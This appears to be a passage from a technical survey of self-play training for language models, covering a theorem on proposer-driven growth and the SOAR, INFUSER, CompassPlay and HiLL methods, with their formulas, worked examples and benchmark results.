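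The system can discard a theorem at any of the t steps needed to reach D_t, so it must start with more samples than it keeps. In the worst case, the number of starting samples needed for each surviving theorem grows as 1/(1 − ε)^t. After 100 rounds, that is 2.7 samples at ε = 1% and about 169 at ε = 5%.

### Why the bound holds

The proof tracks how concentrated the training distribution D_t is. When all theorems have the same number of neighbours, it measures this by the chance that two independent draws from D_t give the same theorem. If D_t is uniform over 1,000 theorems, that chance is 1/1,000.

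A random step spreads the distribution out. The connectivity condition means that at least 1/κ of the edge ends in any finite set belong to edges that lead out of it, so probability can't stay in a small region. The proof uses this to show that each step multiplies the concentration by at most (1 − 1/(2κ²))².

Discarding theorems can undo some of the spreading. If the system discards a share ε of the proposals, the probabilities of the rest rise by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), and the concentration can rise by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)². The two effects together give the fraction in the theorem.

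The last step shows that if D_t has low concentration, the solver can prove many theorems. The solver can prove a share 1 − ε of D_t, and that share must contain many theorems if no single theorem makes up much of D_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the number of theorems is at least (1 − ε)² divided by the concentration. For the uniform distribution over 1,000 theorems and ε = 1%, the bound is about 980, close to the true minimum of 990.

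The theorem counts what the latest solver can prove, and it doesn't guarantee that this solver can still prove everything that earlier ones could.

### Many theorems, few ideas

Exponential growth can also be trivial. Suppose the theorems are 1 + 0 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2 and so on, and each number n is joined to 2n and 2n + 1. Every number except 1 has three neighbours, and the graph is a tree that meets the connectivity condition with κ = 3. Any sensible solver that can prove one of these theorems can prove the next, so the number of provable theorems can grow exponentially while the solver learns only that n + 0 = n.

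Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give an example of even faster growth. Joining known theorems in pairs with "and", then repeatedly joining the results the same way, turns ten theorems into 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, ignoring small factors, without adding any new content.

Real proposers have similar tendencies. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) trained a system called Minimo to write and prove conjectures, starting only from axioms. According to Chen and Li, its conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures also drifted towards a few topics.

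To measure how diverse a solver's knowledge is, Chen and Li count the theorems within τ steps of at least one theorem it can prove, where τ is a small whole number. Suppose two solvers can each prove six theorems, but the first solver's theorems lie in one tight cluster and the second's lie in two. The second solver has more theorems within τ steps, so its knowledge counts as more diverse.

They describe the theorems within τ steps as ones the solver could prove with τ steps of reasoning. The assumptions don't support this for τ above 1. With q = 1/2, the pass rate is at least 1/4 one step away from a provable theorem, but it can be zero two steps away. The description is accurate only if each edge also comes with a way to turn a proof of one theorem into a proof of the other, as in the example with remainders.

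The measure also depends entirely on how the graph is drawn. When the connectivity condition holds and the number of neighbours is limited, every finite set of theorems counts as diverse, even one containing only theorems of the form n + 0 = n. Diversity becomes a separate goal only in graphs with poorly connected clusters.

### A proposer that spreads out

For such graphs, Chen and Li define the diversity of a training distribution D as

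Div_τ(D) = 1 / Σ D_τ(x)²/π(x),

where the sum runs over all theorems x. D_τ is the distribution after τ random steps from D, and π(x) is the share of its time that the random walk spends at x in the long run. The graph is now finite, and the highest possible diversity is 1.

Suppose 1,000 theorems form ten equal clusters. All theorems within a cluster are neighbours, and there are very few edges between clusters. If D consists of ten theorems from one cluster, a random step spreads it over about 100 theorems, and Div₁ is about 0.1. If D has one theorem from each cluster, Div₁ is about 1. A lemma in the paper implies that, with ε = 1%, at least about 98 theorems are within one step of one the solver can prove in the first case, and at least about 980 in the second.

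The improved proposer still moves to a neighbour, but it samples that neighbour with probabilities that maximize the diversity of its next step. To set them, it computes the diffusion similarity of each pair of neighbours, which is how much random walks from the two would overlap after τ steps. Neighbours that lead to the same places share their probability, so a neighbour that leads somewhere new gets more.

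For example, consider a ring of at least five clusters of 100 theorems, where each theorem is linked to the 99 others in its cluster and to one counterpart in each of the two adjacent clusters. The random proposer has a 2 in 101 chance, or about 2%, of leaving the cluster at each step. With τ = 1, the formula in the paper's proof gives the improved proposer a 66% chance of leaving, because the 99 neighbours inside the cluster together get about the same probability as each neighbour outside it, roughly a third.

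For a family of graphs like this one, Chen and Li prove that the improved proposer's guaranteed time to reach near-maximum diversity is shorter by a factor of order M/r², where M is the size of a cluster and r is the number of clusters next to it. This factor compares upper bounds on the two times, which they think are tight in the worst case but haven't proved to be.

The improved proposer may not be reversible, so the growth theorem doesn't automatically apply to it. It also plans from each theorem separately, so it could move from many theorems into the same new cluster at once.

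Computing the overlaps directly is expensive. If each theorem has 100 neighbours, three steps can lead to a million theorems. Chen and Li suggest learning the overlaps instead, by training a network to turn each theorem into an embedding, a list of numbers. The training method, contrastive learning, uses two kinds of pairs. The two theorems in a positive pair, x and x⁺, are the ends of two τ-step walks from the same starting point. In a negative pair, x and x⁻ are independent draws from π. The network h minimizes

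E[(h(x)·h(x⁻))²] − 2E[h(x)·h(x⁺)],

where the dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching numbers. The first term pushes the inner products of unrelated theorems towards zero, and the second raises those of theorems that similar walks can reach.

If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are theorems, their inner products at the minimum equal the diffusion similarities exactly. Shorter embeddings give an approximation under further assumptions. One term of the error bound is divided by the smallest π(x), which is tiny in a large graph, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. It helps that the network needs to learn only the region within τ + 1 steps of the current theorem. The paper includes no experiments with either proposer.

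### From the graph to real provers

Proposers in working systems choose theorems differently than this one does. Dong and Ma train STP's proposer to write conjectures that the solver proves at most a quarter of the time. With q = 1/2, the algorithm in the theorem does almost the opposite, since it keeps everything with a pass rate of at least 1/4, however easy. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reward a proposer for difficulty. The working system most similar to the algorithm is probably AlphaProof, whose fixed proposer also uses earlier variants as starting points for new ones.

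The neighbour oracle is harder to find in practice. A language model can easily write a theorem that resembles another, but similar wording doesn't imply similar difficulty. There is a short proof that x⁴ + y⁴ = z⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers, but proving the same for every exponent above 2 took mathematicians more than 350 years. The third assumption also covers every solver in the class. If one solver is a network that has memorized the proof of one theorem and fails on everything else, that theorem can't have any neighbours, so the class would have to contain only solvers that normal training might produce.

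The proof relies heavily on the second assumption. Chen and Li derive it from standard learning theory, but only by assuming that the class contains a solver that can prove every theorem in the graph. They also assume that training can find the best solver for its data, and that the amount of data needed doesn't depend on which theorems the distribution covers. A real language model can read statements only up to some length, and there are finitely many of those, so the exponential growth would have to stop eventually.

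Nobody appears to have measured whether real theorems meet the connectivity condition. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mapped 308,129 entries in Lean's main library, but its 8.4 million edges represent dependencies between entries, not whether they are equally hard for a solver. Someone could test the third assumption by comparing the pass rates of many solvers on pairs of similar theorems. The fifth assumption is harder to test because it covers every finite set in an infinite graph, so no sample could confirm it.

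Indirect evidence suggests that the mathematics people value may not meet the connectivity condition. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, studied how definitions in the same library build on each other. They infer that human mathematics grows only polynomially inside an exponentially growing space of formal deductions. A graph with a limit on the number of neighbours can't meet the condition if it grows polynomially. For example, in a flat grid, a square of m by m points has 4m² neighbours in total but only 4m edges leading out, so the ratio is m, which grows with the square. This evidence is only suggestive because the data concern the lengths and nesting of definitions, not pass rates. If the result carries over, a random proposer could achieve exponential growth mostly by proposing theorems that nobody wants.

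Chen and Li acknowledge two other limits. The proposer's steps depend on the class of solvers but not on the current solver's particular weaknesses. The proposer also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to conjecture that X implies Z.

Proving a growing number of theorems also doesn't guarantee that the solver will reach a particular hard one. On the tree, each random step has a one in three chance of moving towards a given target and a two in three chance of moving away. A walk that starts k steps from the target therefore has a probability of (1/2)^k of ever reaching it, or about one in a million for k = 20. Running more walks helps, but the number needed doubles with each extra step between the start and the target. On the line, where the growth theorem fails, a random walk eventually reaches every theorem, though it may take a very long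 time.

The growth theorem therefore doesn't predict what share of a fixed list of targets the solver will prove. Bailey and colleagues and *CompassPlay* measure that share. In Self-Guided Self-Play, conjectures from a proposer that never saw the targets didn't raise it.

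## SOAR and INFUSER: rewarding questions for the solver's progress

A pass rate of one half shows that the solver can still improve on a question, but not that the improvement will help with other questions. *GASP* (2026) calls this the main weakness of proposer-solver training, since many hard problems aren't informative. Self-Guided Self-Play addressed it by showing the proposer an unsolved theorem and having a judge rate each conjecture's relevance. A more direct approach is to train the solver on the new questions, test it on the target problems, and reward the proposer for any improvement.

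### The two-level problem

Let θ stand for the solver's weights and φ for the proposer's. The proposer writes a set X of questions with answers. Training on X changes the solver's weights from θ to U(θ, X). If A(θ) is the solver's accuracy on some target problems, the proposer should solve

max over φ of E[A(U(θ, X)) − A(θ)], where X comes from the proposer with weights φ.

The problem has two levels because the proposer's reward depends on the result of another optimization, the solver's training. The solver learns to match the answers in X, whether or not they are correct, and the proposer earns a reward only if this training raises accuracy on the target problems. A question about a coin flip should therefore earn nothing on average.

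Calculating how a small change in φ affects the final accuracy would mean going back through every step of the solver's training, which takes too much computation for a large language model. SOAR instead runs the training and measures the gain, while INFUSER estimates the gain from gradients.

### SOAR: train a copy and measure the gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, start with two copies of one model. Each round of the outer loop, which trains the proposer, contains an inner loop that trains solvers:

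1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, and the system divides them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the current solver train on each set for ten reinforcement-learning steps.
3. The 16 trained copies and the current solver all attempt the same 64 target problems. A set's reward is the average gain in accuracy of the four copies that trained on it.
4. Every question in a set receives the set's reward, and a policy gradient updates the proposer. The system then discards the trained copies.

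Each set's baseline is the mean reward of the other three sets. If the four gains are 3, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points, the advantages are about +2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33.

The proposer never sees a target problem. In early trials, the researchers put sample questions in its prompt, and it often copied them.

If the solver always restarted from the same weights, the proposer would learn only how to help a solver at that level. SOAR therefore promotes a trained copy to be the new starting solver when the mean gain over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point. It picks the set with the highest gain and, from the four copies trained on that set, the one with the median gain. SOAR then measures later gains from this new start, so the proposer has to find questions that help a better solver. No run had more than four promotions.

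The reward is coarse, because with 64 problems a single problem changes the score by more than one percentage point. Averaging over four copies reduces the noise, but a useless question in a good set still gets the same reward as the useful ones.

### Problems the model failed 128 times

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, and three collections of competition mathematics problems: MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench. Sundaram and colleagues kept only the problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts, and used half of each collection's remaining problems for training and half for testing. The test sets contain 360 problems from MATH, 714 from HARP and 158 from OlympiadBench.

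A problem that the model fails 128 times can still have a pass rate above zero. If the pass rate is 1 in 400, the problem has a 73% chance of getting through this filter, and about an 8% chance of being solved at least once in 32 new attempts. Sundaram and colleagues explain that this is why the untrained model can solve some of these problems when they test it again.

To test the proposer's questions, the researchers trained fresh solvers on them together with the hard training problems. They tested both new questions from the final proposer and the "promotion questions", the sets that led to promotions during the run. The table shows the percentage of test problems the solver got right at least once in 32 attempts, with standard deviations across runs.

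| Solver's training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Hard problems and questions from a difficulty-rewarded proposer | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| Hard problems and questions from SOAR's final proposer | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's promotion questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 random problems from MATH's training set | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |

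SOAR roughly doubled the score on MATH compared with training on the hard problems alone. The solver's success rate on a single attempt remained low, rising from 0.5% to 1.7%. Promotion questions from the HARP runs also raised the score from 6.9% to 12.0% on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the proposer.

In the last row, a random sample of 128 human-written problems did better than SOAR's questions on MATH and about as well on HARP. SOAR is therefore mainly useful where easier problems aren't already available.

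Training on an untrained proposer's questions also beat training on the hard problems alone, and some solvers trained this way did as well as those trained on SOAR's questions. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the model could already write useful questions and that SOAR made it do so more reliably. Training the proposer to write useful questions did not make it better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself.

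### Difficulty as a rival reward

For the difficulty-rewarded proposer in the table, the researchers kept SOAR's procedure but rewarded each set of questions by its average 1 − p, counting questions the solver never got right as zero. One of the three proposers trained this way wrote questions that helped solvers little or not at all on any of the three collections, which helps explain the large spread on MATH.

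The difficulty reward also made the questions much more alike. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For 128 questions, the untrained proposer scored 34.9. SOAR's proposers scored 32.0 when trained on MATH and 34.7 when trained on HARP, while the difficulty-rewarded proposers scored 10.8.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to difficulty rewards. R-Zero and Absolute Zero reward each question separately, but this baseline gave all 64 questions in a set the same average reward. It also had no repetition penalty, which mattered a great deal in R-Zero. The five-point difference on MATH is suggestive but not conclusive, because it is based on only three difficulty-rewarded proposers and four SOAR proposers per collection.

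### Good questions with wrong answers

SOAR does not check the answers its proposer writes, and most are wrong. Sundaram and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each question was well-posed (complete and solvable) and whether its answer was correct.

| Source of questions | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Difficulty-rewarded proposer | 63.5% | 55.5% |
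| SOAR's final proposer | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's promotion questions | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Sundaram's slides, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, include some of the questions. One asks for the roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 and has the correct answer, 1, 2 and 3. Another asks for "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) and has the answer 2, although the question doesn't give a value for f(x).

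The proposer rewarded for difficulty produced by far the most correct answers, but the solver learned less from its questions than from SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure and coherence matter more than whether its answer is correct, at least for a solver that is stuck.

This could be true partly because a wrong answer key often does little harm. If the solver never gives the key's wrong answer, no attempt earns the reward for correctness, so the question has little effect. If the solver sometimes gives that answer, training reinforces the mistake but may also reinforce useful steps along the way.

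The table doesn't establish the conclusion, though. The promotion questions were well-posed only about one percentage point more often than the difficulty-rewarded ones, so well-posedness can't explain why they worked better. Variety is a more likely explanation, which Sundaram and colleagues also suggest. A proper test would correct the answers in one set of questions and leave everything else unchanged. The closest test so far is Li and colleagues' repair of invalid R-Zero questions, which supports the idea that well-posed questions matter but doesn't test the effect of wrong answers to valid questions.

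### What the measurement costs

One SOAR run with a 3-billion-parameter model took 48 to 60 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Training one fresh solver afterwards took about 96 GPU-hours.

To see whether extra computation alone could explain SOAR's gains, Sundaram and colleagues trained a solver on the hard MATH problems with 128 attempts per problem instead of 32. This raised the solver's score from 9.6% to 12.4%, well below SOAR's score. But a SOAR run uses 16 to 20 times as much compute as training one solver, so quadrupling the attempts still leaves the solver with much less compute than SOAR. Training for longer wouldn't have helped, because scores on the hard problems fell late in training.

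### Estimating the gain from gradients

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, avoid the inner training runs. Let A(θ) now be the expected accuracy when the solver samples its answers, so that it changes smoothly with the weights. If one training step changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

A(θ + Δ) ≈ A(θ) + ∇A(θ)·Δ.

The gradient ∇A(θ) lists how fast target accuracy changes with each weight, and the dot is the inner product. Suppose the solver takes a plain gradient step, with learning rate η, on N questions whose gradients are g₁ to g_N. Then Δ is η times their average, and the gain is approximately

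(η/N) · [∇A(θ)·g₁ + … + ∇A(θ)·g_N].

Each question contributes its own term, called its influence. A question is useful if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target gradient and harmful if it points the opposite way. The system can therefore score every question separately without updating the solver. The approximation's error is proportional to the square of the step length, so it matters little when steps are small.

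Consider a solver with just two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Let S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals 1/2 at z = 0 and has a slope of 1/4 there. The solver's pass rates are

- S(1.2a + 1.6b) on the target problems
- S(1.6a + 1.2b) on question 1
- S(1.6a − 1.2b) on question 2
- S(−2b) on question 3

Every pass rate starts at 1/2, so a difficulty reward gives the three questions the same score. The target gradient is (1.2, 1.6)/4 = (0.3, 0.4). The table shows the effect of one step on each question when η = 0.1.

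| Question | Gradient | Inner product with (0.3, 0.4) | Predicted gain on target | Actual target pass rate after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.24 | +0.024 | 0.524 |
| 2 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | −0.20 | −0.020 | 0.480 |

All three gradients have the same length, so the solver initially improves equally fast on each question. But only question 1 makes the solver better at the target, and question 3 makes it worse. The approximation works well here because the step is small. With η = 2, the predicted gain from question 1 would be 0.48, but the actual gain would be only 0.37.

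Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Suppose this estimate is 1 for a and 0.1 for b. Question 2 then moves the weights in the direction (0.4, −3). The inner product of this direction with the target gradient is 0.12 − 1.2 = −1.08, so the question is harmful, although it looked neutral before this scaling.

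INFUSER therefore rescales each question's gradient in this way before comparing it with the target gradient. The question's score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. A raw inner product would favour questions with long answers, because these tend to have longer gradients. The score leaves out AdamW's momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, and treats each question as if it were the only one in its batch.

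### One round of INFUSER

INFUSER's proposer works from 12,260 passages of science textbooks. Its target problems are 800 science questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. In each round:

1. The solver answers each target question eight times, which gives an estimate of the target gradient.
2. The proposer reads 128 passages and writes eight questions with answers for each.
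3. The solver answers each new question eight times, which gives the question's gradient and its influence score.
4. The proposer trains on the influence scores, and the solver then trains on the questions.

The system checks the format of the questions but not whether their answers are right.

If all eight questions from one passage had nearly the same influence, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn small random differences into large advantages. INFUSER instead divides by the sum of the passage's standard deviation and the average standard deviation over all passages in the batch. When a passage's standard deviation is a tenth of the average, its advantages have a standard deviation of 1/11, compared with 1 under GRPO.

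### Does the influence reward help?

The table compares average accuracy on four general-reasoning benchmarks and six mathematics and physics benchmarks. INFUSER's figures are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Method | 4B, general | 4B, maths and physics | 8B, general | 8B, maths and physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.5 | 21.3 | 34.4 | 26.1 |
| R-Zero | 32.2 | 25.1 | 37.1 | 28.5 |
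| Absolute Zero | 32.9 | 26.5 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| INFUSER | 35.4 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 31.5 |

INFUSER has the highest score in three of the four columns, but it also had textbooks and 800 questions with known answers, which the other two systems lacked. A fairer test of its reward is a comparison with a frozen proposer, which gets the same textbooks but never trains. In single runs, the 8B model gained 7.2 points in mathematics with INFUSER and 2.6 with the frozen proposer. On general reasoning, the gains were about 7.2 and 6.0 points, respectively. With a frozen proposer of 32 billion parameters, the gains were 3.3 points in mathematics and 7.5 on general reasoning.

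The mathematics result is less certain than the size of the difference makes it look, because scores varied between runs. INFUSER's three main runs scored 33.3, 32.9 and 28.3 in mathematics and physics. In the weakest run, the solver had begun to write much shorter answers. Adding mathematics problems with known answers to the loop reduced the standard deviation between runs from 2.8 points to 0.5, but lowered scores in the other subjects by about one point.

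Chen and colleagues came close to INFUSER's results by training the solver directly on the 800 target questions, with no proposer. The solver gained 6.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 on general reasoning. It had mostly memorized the target questions, scoring 86.5% on them, but it still scored 38.4% on the 9,038 other science questions in SuperGPQA, compared with 39.2% for INFUSER. Chen and colleagues object that high-quality questions are scarce, and those used for training can no longer measure progress. Someone with 800 good questions and a small budget might still reasonably accept that drawback.

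With fewer target questions, training the proposer can do harm. Chen and colleagues varied the number of target questions for the 4B model and compared the average score over all benchmarks:

| Target questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (frozen proposer) | 33.15 |
| 100 | 32.14 |
| 200 | 32.41 |
| 400 | 33.30 |
| 800 | 33.54 |

A small sample gives a poor estimate of the target gradient, so the proposer learns to write questions for the wrong target. Even with 800 questions, training the proposer added only 0.39 points to the 4B model's average. It helped OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT more, which had already learned to follow instructions. That model's average rose from 27.7 to 28.7 with a frozen proposer and to 29.8 with INFUSER.

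The influence scores fell close to zero within about 20 rounds. To test whether the proposer had stopped learning, Chen and colleagues froze the solver and kept training the proposer. The score then rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082. They think that in normal training the solver quickly learns what it can from the new questions, which changes what it needs next. The proposer can still learn when the average score is low, because it learns from differences between questions.

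### CompassPlay: gradients of verified solutions

INFUSER's gradients show which weight changes would earn the solver more reward, while *CompassPlay*'s gradients, including those in its Lean experiments, show which changes would make a known correct solution more likely. In the coding version, the proposer's reward is the cosine between the gradient for a proposed task and the average gradient for a fixed set of reference problems. Tasks on which the solver always succeeds or always fails don't qualify.

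The coding experiment used Absolute Zero's tasks and the 7B coding model, but its reference set was 32 mathematics problems with written solutions. The solver never trained on these problems. Over three runs, CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, 1.5 and 2.7 points higher than with the difficulty reward.

The 2.7-point gain in mathematics is less certain than the 1.5-point gain in coding, because CompassPlay's mathematics average had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs. The coding gain was more consistent, which is surprising because the reward was based on mathematics problems. The reference problems may favour careful reasoning in general rather than mathematics in particular.

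The researchers also compared the cosine with the raw inner product, using one run of each. Late in training, the cosine run scored 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics.

### Cost, bias and target problems

The three systems trade accuracy of measurement against cost:

| | SOAR | INFUSER | CompassPlay (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Measured gain after ten training steps | Estimated gain from one small step | Similarity to the gradient of reference solutions |
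| Reward applies to | A set of 64 questions | Each question | Each question |
| Target problems | 359 (MATH) or 714 (HARP), with answers | 800, with answers | 32, with written solutions |
| Cost of one run | 1,500–1,900 GPU-hours (3B model) | 384 (4B) or 614 (8B) GPU-hours | 95 GPU-hours (7B model) |

The compute figures aren't directly comparable, because the chips, models and lengths of training differ. *CompassPlay* includes a more controlled comparison, which runs a new version of SOAR on the same model and hardware as CompassPlay. Each round took about 5.5 GPU-hours for SOAR and 0.5 for CompassPlay. SOAR's solver ended up less accurate than before training, but this is weak evidence about SOAR, because the researchers ran it only once, for 20 rounds, with five departures from the original method.

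Estimating gradients still takes much more compute than using a difficulty reward, which needs only the pass rates that the loop already collects. In INFUSER, finding the target gradient and scoring questions takes up more than half of each round. A CompassPlay round takes 37% longer than one with the difficulty reward. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was slightly ahead on coding and mathematics, but after 69 GPU-hours CompassPlay led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 points on mathematics.

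SOAR's reward is a noisy but nearly unbiased measure of the effect of ten training steps. INFUSER's and CompassPlay's rewards are less noisy for the same amount of computation, but they are biased. Neither accounts for how questions in a batch interact, and the cosine discards the size of each question's effect. CompassPlay also computes its gradients for imitating a solution, although the solver learns by reinforcement. None of the three rewards measures benefits that appear only after much more training.

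All three rewards also depend on the choice of target problems. The Lean version of CompassPlay needs no outside problems, but its reward is higher for conjectures that resemble what the solver has already learned, which is why its proposer learned to copy. *GASP* instead shows the targets to its proposer, which writes an easier variant of a hard coding problem and then a harder variant of the easier one. This raised the share of test problems solved within 20 attempts by 2.5% compared with a proposer without this guidance.

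Very hard targets are a particular problem for INFUSER because its target gradient comes from the solver's own attempts, and it is zero for any problem on which every attempt fails. If the solver succeeds on 1 in 400 attempts, only about 2% of problems would have a success in eight attempts, or about seven of SOAR's 359 MATH training problems. The reward would then depend almost entirely on those seven. This limits INFUSER in a case where Chen and colleagues argue that a proposer can help, by writing easier problems when the targets are too difficult for direct training. CompassPlay can get a gradient from a problem that the solver always fails, but only if someone has already written a solution.

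## HiLL: hints written from failed attempts

When the solver always fails a problem, SOAR writes easier problems as stepping stones. Another approach is to keep the hard problem and add a hint, so that the solver succeeds on some attempts and GRPO has right and wrong answers to compare. The solver gets hints only during training, not at test time.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a proposer to write these hints. Their system is called HiLL.

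### From a failed group to a hinted one

HiLL acts only when all eight of the solver's attempts at a question fail, because GRPO then has a gradient of zero. It works as follows:

1. The proposer receives the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution. It writes four candidate hints, each one to three sentences long and preceded by a short diagnosis of the mistake.
2. A check rejects any hint that breaks the format, makes the prompt too long, or gives away the answer or a key intermediate result. A rejected hint earns −0.2.
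3. The solver attempts the question eight times with each remaining hint.
4. Each of these hints earns a reward based on the results. If the highest reward is positive, the eight attempts made with that hint replace the failed ones in the solver's training batch.
5. GRPO updates the solver on the batch and the proposer on its hints.

The solver's update makes the right answers more likely given the question and the hint together. The solver uses the same weights when the hint is absent, so it improves on the question alone only if the effect of the update carries over.

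### Why success with a hint may not carry over

Suppose the solver is stuck because it hasn't simplified x² − 5x + 6. Xia and colleagues compare two hints. The first, "Try factoring the left-hand side," suggests a step the solver could have found by itself. The second gives the result of that step, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). Both hints can lead to right answers, but with the second the solver may learn only how to continue from a factorization it has been given.

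Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) found a similar effect when they used the opening of a human-written solution as the hint. In one run, they told the solver to continue without repeating or rewording any of the hint. Compared with a solver that was free to go back over the earlier steps, it solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it. Their explanation is that a solver that backtracks also practises from points it could reach without the hint.

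Too many hints can also hurt training. In *Teach to Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several hints per failed question. Its accuracy without hints rose faster at first than with one hint per question, but later fell. The gradients from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly at right angles, so progress on one did little to improve the other.

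### Signal creation and signal transfer

HiLL's reward for a valid hint is the product of two terms:

R = [1 − p_h^G − (1 − p_h)^G] · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0)/T).

The first term, signal creation, is the probability that a group of G = 8 attempts contains both right and wrong answers, given the solver's pass rate with the hint, p_h. It is about 0.90 or more when p_h is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any hint that produces between two and six right answers out of eight gets close to the maximum.

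The second term is signal transfer, which depends on how much the right answers rely on the hint. For a right answer τ to question q with hint h, the hint reliance is

ρ(τ) = ln π(τ | q + h) − ln π(τ | q),

where π is the probability that the solver gives that exact answer. HiLL divides this by the answer's length in tokens and averages over the right answers to get ρ̂. The constant T, set to 0.3, controls how severely the reward penalizes reliance.

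For example, suppose a question has only two correct solutions, each 20 tokens long. Without a hint, the solver writes the first, which uses a familiar method, 3% of the time. It writes the second, which needs an unusual substitution, 0.03% of the time. The probability that all eight attempts fail is about 78%. Hint A suggests the familiar method and raises the first solution's probability to 50%. Hint B supplies the substitution and raises the second's to 50%. With either hint, the solver never writes the other solution.

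| | Hint A | Hint B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the hint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signal creation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hint reliance, ρ | ln(0.5/0.03) = 2.81 | ln(0.5/0.0003) = 7.42 |
| Reliance per token, ρ̂ | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Signal transfer | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The hints work equally well, but hint A receives more than twice the reward because it leads to a solution the solver already writes occasionally.

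### What the transfer theorem proves

Xia and colleagues support the second term with a short theorem. If p is the pass rate without the hint and ρ_c is the average of ρ over right answers, then

ρ_c = ln(p_h/p) + D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the solver's right answers with the hint and its right answers without it. D is never negative, so p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ_c).

In the example, this guarantees a pass rate without a hint of at least 3% for hint A and 0.03% for hint B. The true rate is 3.03% in both cases. The theorem applies to the current solver and doesn't predict how much training with either hint will raise that rate.

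The guarantee also applies to total reliance, while the reward uses reliance per token. For a 1,000-token answer with a reliance of 0.01 per token, signal transfer is high, at 0.97. But the total reliance is 10, so the theorem guarantees only that p is at least 0.00005 times p_h. The transfer term is therefore a plausible rule of thumb whose value has to be tested in experiments.

### A hint that gave the answer away

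The transfer term made hints shorter and less mathematical. In one problem, the solver must find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. HiLL's hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate it, and with this hint the solver succeeded on about one attempt in eight. A proposer trained without the transfer term wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, and with that hint the solver succeeded on three in eight.

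Another published example is less reassuring because HiLL's hint reveals an intermediate result and nearly gives away the answer, although the proposer's instructions forbid revealing either. The question gives a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and asks for the shorter diagonal. The hint includes a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10, where 12 is the intermediate result 33 − 21. It also mentions "a result just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25. The solver attempted the question with this hint, so the check must have accepted it.

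The transfer term can miss such leaks. Suppose the solver writes an ordinary 500-token attempt and copies only the final number from the hint. If the hint makes that number 1,000 times more likely and changes nothing else, reliance per token is 0.014 and signal transfer is still about 0.95.

### Results

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) had trained two solvers on 15,000 mathematics problems with several methods. Xia and colleagues used the same solvers and problems and took their baseline scores from that paper. The table shows the solvers' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when tested without hints.

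| Training | Who writes the hints | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | – | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Scaf-GRPO | GPT-5.2, fixed | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| SAGE | The solver | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the transfer term | Trained proposer | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | Trained proposer | 24.6 | 44.2 |

HiLL also had the highest average on two benchmarks outside mathematics, 2.2 and 3.6 points above GRPO. But each training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model, which failed fewer groups. All methods ran for 500 steps, so GRPO used much less computation.

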